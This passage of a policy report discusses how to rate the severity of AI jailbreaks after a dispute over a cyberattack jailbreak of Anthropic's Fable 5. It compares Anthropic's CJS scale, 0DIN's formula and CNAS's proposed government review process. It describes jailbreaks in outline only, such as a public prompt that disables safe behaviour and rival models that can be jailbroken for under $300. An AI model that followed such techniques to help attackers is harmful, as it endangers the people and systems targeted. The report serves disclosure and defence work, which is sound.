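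Anthropic acknowledged that the repair's new check flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, and in July complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that still got in their way.

### A scale from 0 to 4

At the time of the dispute, there was no agreed standard for judging a jailbreak's severity, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published an early version as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates a jailbreak on four axes.

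| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they have | Existing tools do as well | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks it works on | One flaw only | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
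| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The developer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: informational (CJS-0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

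Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. It doesn't say how many times, but if the factor were three, a critical jailbreak would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as serious as a low one. Adding scores suits such a scale. If each point on an axis doubled the danger, scores of 3 and 2 would mean factors of 8 and 4, and multiplying those factors gives 32, the same as 2 raised to the sum of the scores (2⁵).

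Very different jailbreaks can get the same total. A jailbreak that gets a model to find one disastrous flaw in software that banks everywhere use might score 4, 0, 1 and 0, for a total of 5. One that gives beginners a little help with several tasks might score 1, 2, 1 and 1, which is also 5. To account for this, Anthropic treats the total as a minimum, so a developer may raise the level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, or a weakness that nobody can fix soon.

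The last axis, discoverability, gives zero to a technique that a trusted finder keeps secret and full marks to one that is already public, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but it would also let a developer say that the researcher had made the flaw worse, even if the warning helped users. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic itself publicly described the gist of the technique on 12 June.

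### The moving baseline

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, which changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before anyone else knew of it, the gain would have been very large and the jailbreak severe. Essentially the same output today would add nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw, so the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

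A rating therefore needs a date and may need revising. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the highest and lowest ratings among Anthropic's other examples. A public prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while getting a model to reproduce a database attack from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would also rate CJS-0, because other models could do the same work. But if the technique would also have let Fable 5 find flaws that no other model can, the gain would be high. The scale helps explain why the two sides disagreed, but settling the disagreement would require the missing tests.

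Measuring severity against other companies' models also has a weakness. If a careless rival releases a model that helps with attacks as readily as a jailbroken Fable 5, jailbreaks of Fable 5 are rated less severe even though the world has become more dangerous. The definition is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw one product, since withdrawing it would achieve little while similar models remain available, but it is a poor guide to the safety of the whole industry.

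Rival models' safeguards differ a great deal. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or computer attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. Anthropic's draft leaves open whether a rival's model that can be jailbroken this cheaply counts as an existing tool. That question didn't matter for Amazon's finding, because Anthropic said the other models needed no bypass.

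### Should a developer rate its own flaws?

A developer knows its model best and can run the comparison quickly, but it also loses money if the rating is high. Anthropic, for example, had filed to sell shares to the public, and its most advanced models were offline. Forbidding developers to lower a rating helps little if they choose the scores in the first place.

Other raters have interests too. Whoever finds a jailbreak may want a bigger reward or more attention, and a rival may want the product off the market. Officials may dislike the company, as Senator Mark Warner suggested when he told CyberScoop that the administration made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic".

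Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will lack credibility. It recommends that a body with broader membership own the scale, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance and is developing its own scale for AI flaws. The writer is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. The independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed for disputed flaws would also suit this purpose.

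The history of severity scores for software flaws suggests caution in using a jailbreak severity scale, whoever maintains it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. It gave companies and regulators a shared way to describe severity, but many of them used the score alone to decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research that found this no better than choosing flaws at random. A system that instead estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days can reportedly achieve the same protection with an eighth of the work. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS.

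Anthropic's scale avoids part of this problem because two of its axes measure how easily attackers could obtain and use a technique. But the scale doesn't account for what the model is connected to. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in one that answers customers' questions.

Scales can also disagree about which flaws are worst. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* presents another formula:

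score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3T + 0.3F)

V is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak defeats, M is the share of models it defeats, T is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and F is how well the answers deliver what the attacker asked for. A jailbreak that makes every model explain something from a school textbook could score the full 10, although it gives attackers nothing new and would be CJS-0. Another jailbreak might reveal an unknown flaw in banking software but work on only one model in ten, from one company in five. If it can't be adapted to other subjects, T is zero, and even with perfect answers it scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.3) = 3.65.

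0DIN's score measures how widely safeguards have failed, so it would help a developer looking for transferable flaws. It would be a bad basis for an emergency order because it does not account for what attackers can already do.

### Proposals for a government procedure

While Fable 5 was still offline, the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, proposed a way to handle the next case. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) wants CAISI and the NSA to meet developers every month to keep track of whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for new reports:

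1. Receive the report.
2. Reproduce the jailbreak and try variations on it.
3. Test it against other companies' models.
4. Judge how severe it is.
5. Share the result within the government.
6. Authorise publication in a way that limits the danger.

Government testers could have addressed June's main dispute by trying Amazon's technique on harder flaws and checking Anthropic's claim about rival models before anyone issued an order. Their findings would have been more credible than Anthropic's, although an agency under political pressure isn't fully independent either.

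CNAS would judge a jailbreak's severity by its universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's criteria of breadth, capability gain and discoverability, respectively, but depth has no close counterpart. Depth describes whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a long conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself, which matters more as companies give models more independence.

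The government would then match its response to the severity. It might ask for a patch, require users to prove their identity, or, in the worst cases, cut off public access. It could also help likely targets protect themselves, which would be useful even if nobody could repair the model.

The most worrying proposal for open research is that agencies authorise publication. CNAS doesn't say whether this would bind a university researcher who found a jailbreak independently. If it did, the government would gain the power to block papers, which even the affected developer usually lacks. A legal deadline for the agencies' decision, with publication allowed if they missed it, would reduce the risk of indefinite secrecy.

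Security rules have gone too far before. According to Luta Security, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added controls in 2013 on software for breaking into computers. The wording was so broad that it also covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Moussouris helped negotiate exemptions, which took years. The Fable 5 order restricted access to a model and didn't prohibit papers. But even if Anthropic had been able to keep Fable 5 running for Americans, foreign researchers in the United States would have lost access and could not have tested whether Amazon's technique worked.

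Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". He said that it used powers lawmakers had not designed for models used over the internet, and that it might conflict with free speech, since American courts have protected published computer code.

The case could also change how companies report flaws. If reporting a jailbreak to officials can take a competitor's model off the market, some companies will have a reason to do so early. Developers may then be more reluctant to let other companies test their models. Nobody has shown that either has happened, though an Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about having "snitched" on Anthropic.

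### What was in place by November 2026

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to give it earlier access to new models and their safeguards. It also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. Anyone who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic should now expect the government to learn of it, perhaps long before the public does. Anthropic's promise doesn't bind other developers. In August, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* still described jailbreak reporting as dysfunctional.

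The government created two related procedures, but neither was designed to rate jailbreaks. In July the White House launched a clearinghouse that, as Moussouris describes it, checks reports of software flaws and decides which to fix first. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices cover harmful actions that nobody instructed an AI agent to take. That excludes jailbreaks, because the attacker directs the model.

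The industry made further progress on a common scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which scores four components from 0 to 3. The forum invited comments until 21 December and did not want anyone to rely on the ratings yet. Its members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kumari, *Explained*), so the objection to developers rating their own products still applies. Kumari also describes the framework as a scale for bypasses of cybersecurity safeguards. Like Anthropic's draft, it would therefore be of little use for rating a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon.

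*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from mid-November, said that AI still had "no common measuring stick". It called for NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies to define hazard levels within six months, much as the government already does for nuclear sites. Those levels would apply to whole models, so officials would still need a way to rate individual jailbreaks.
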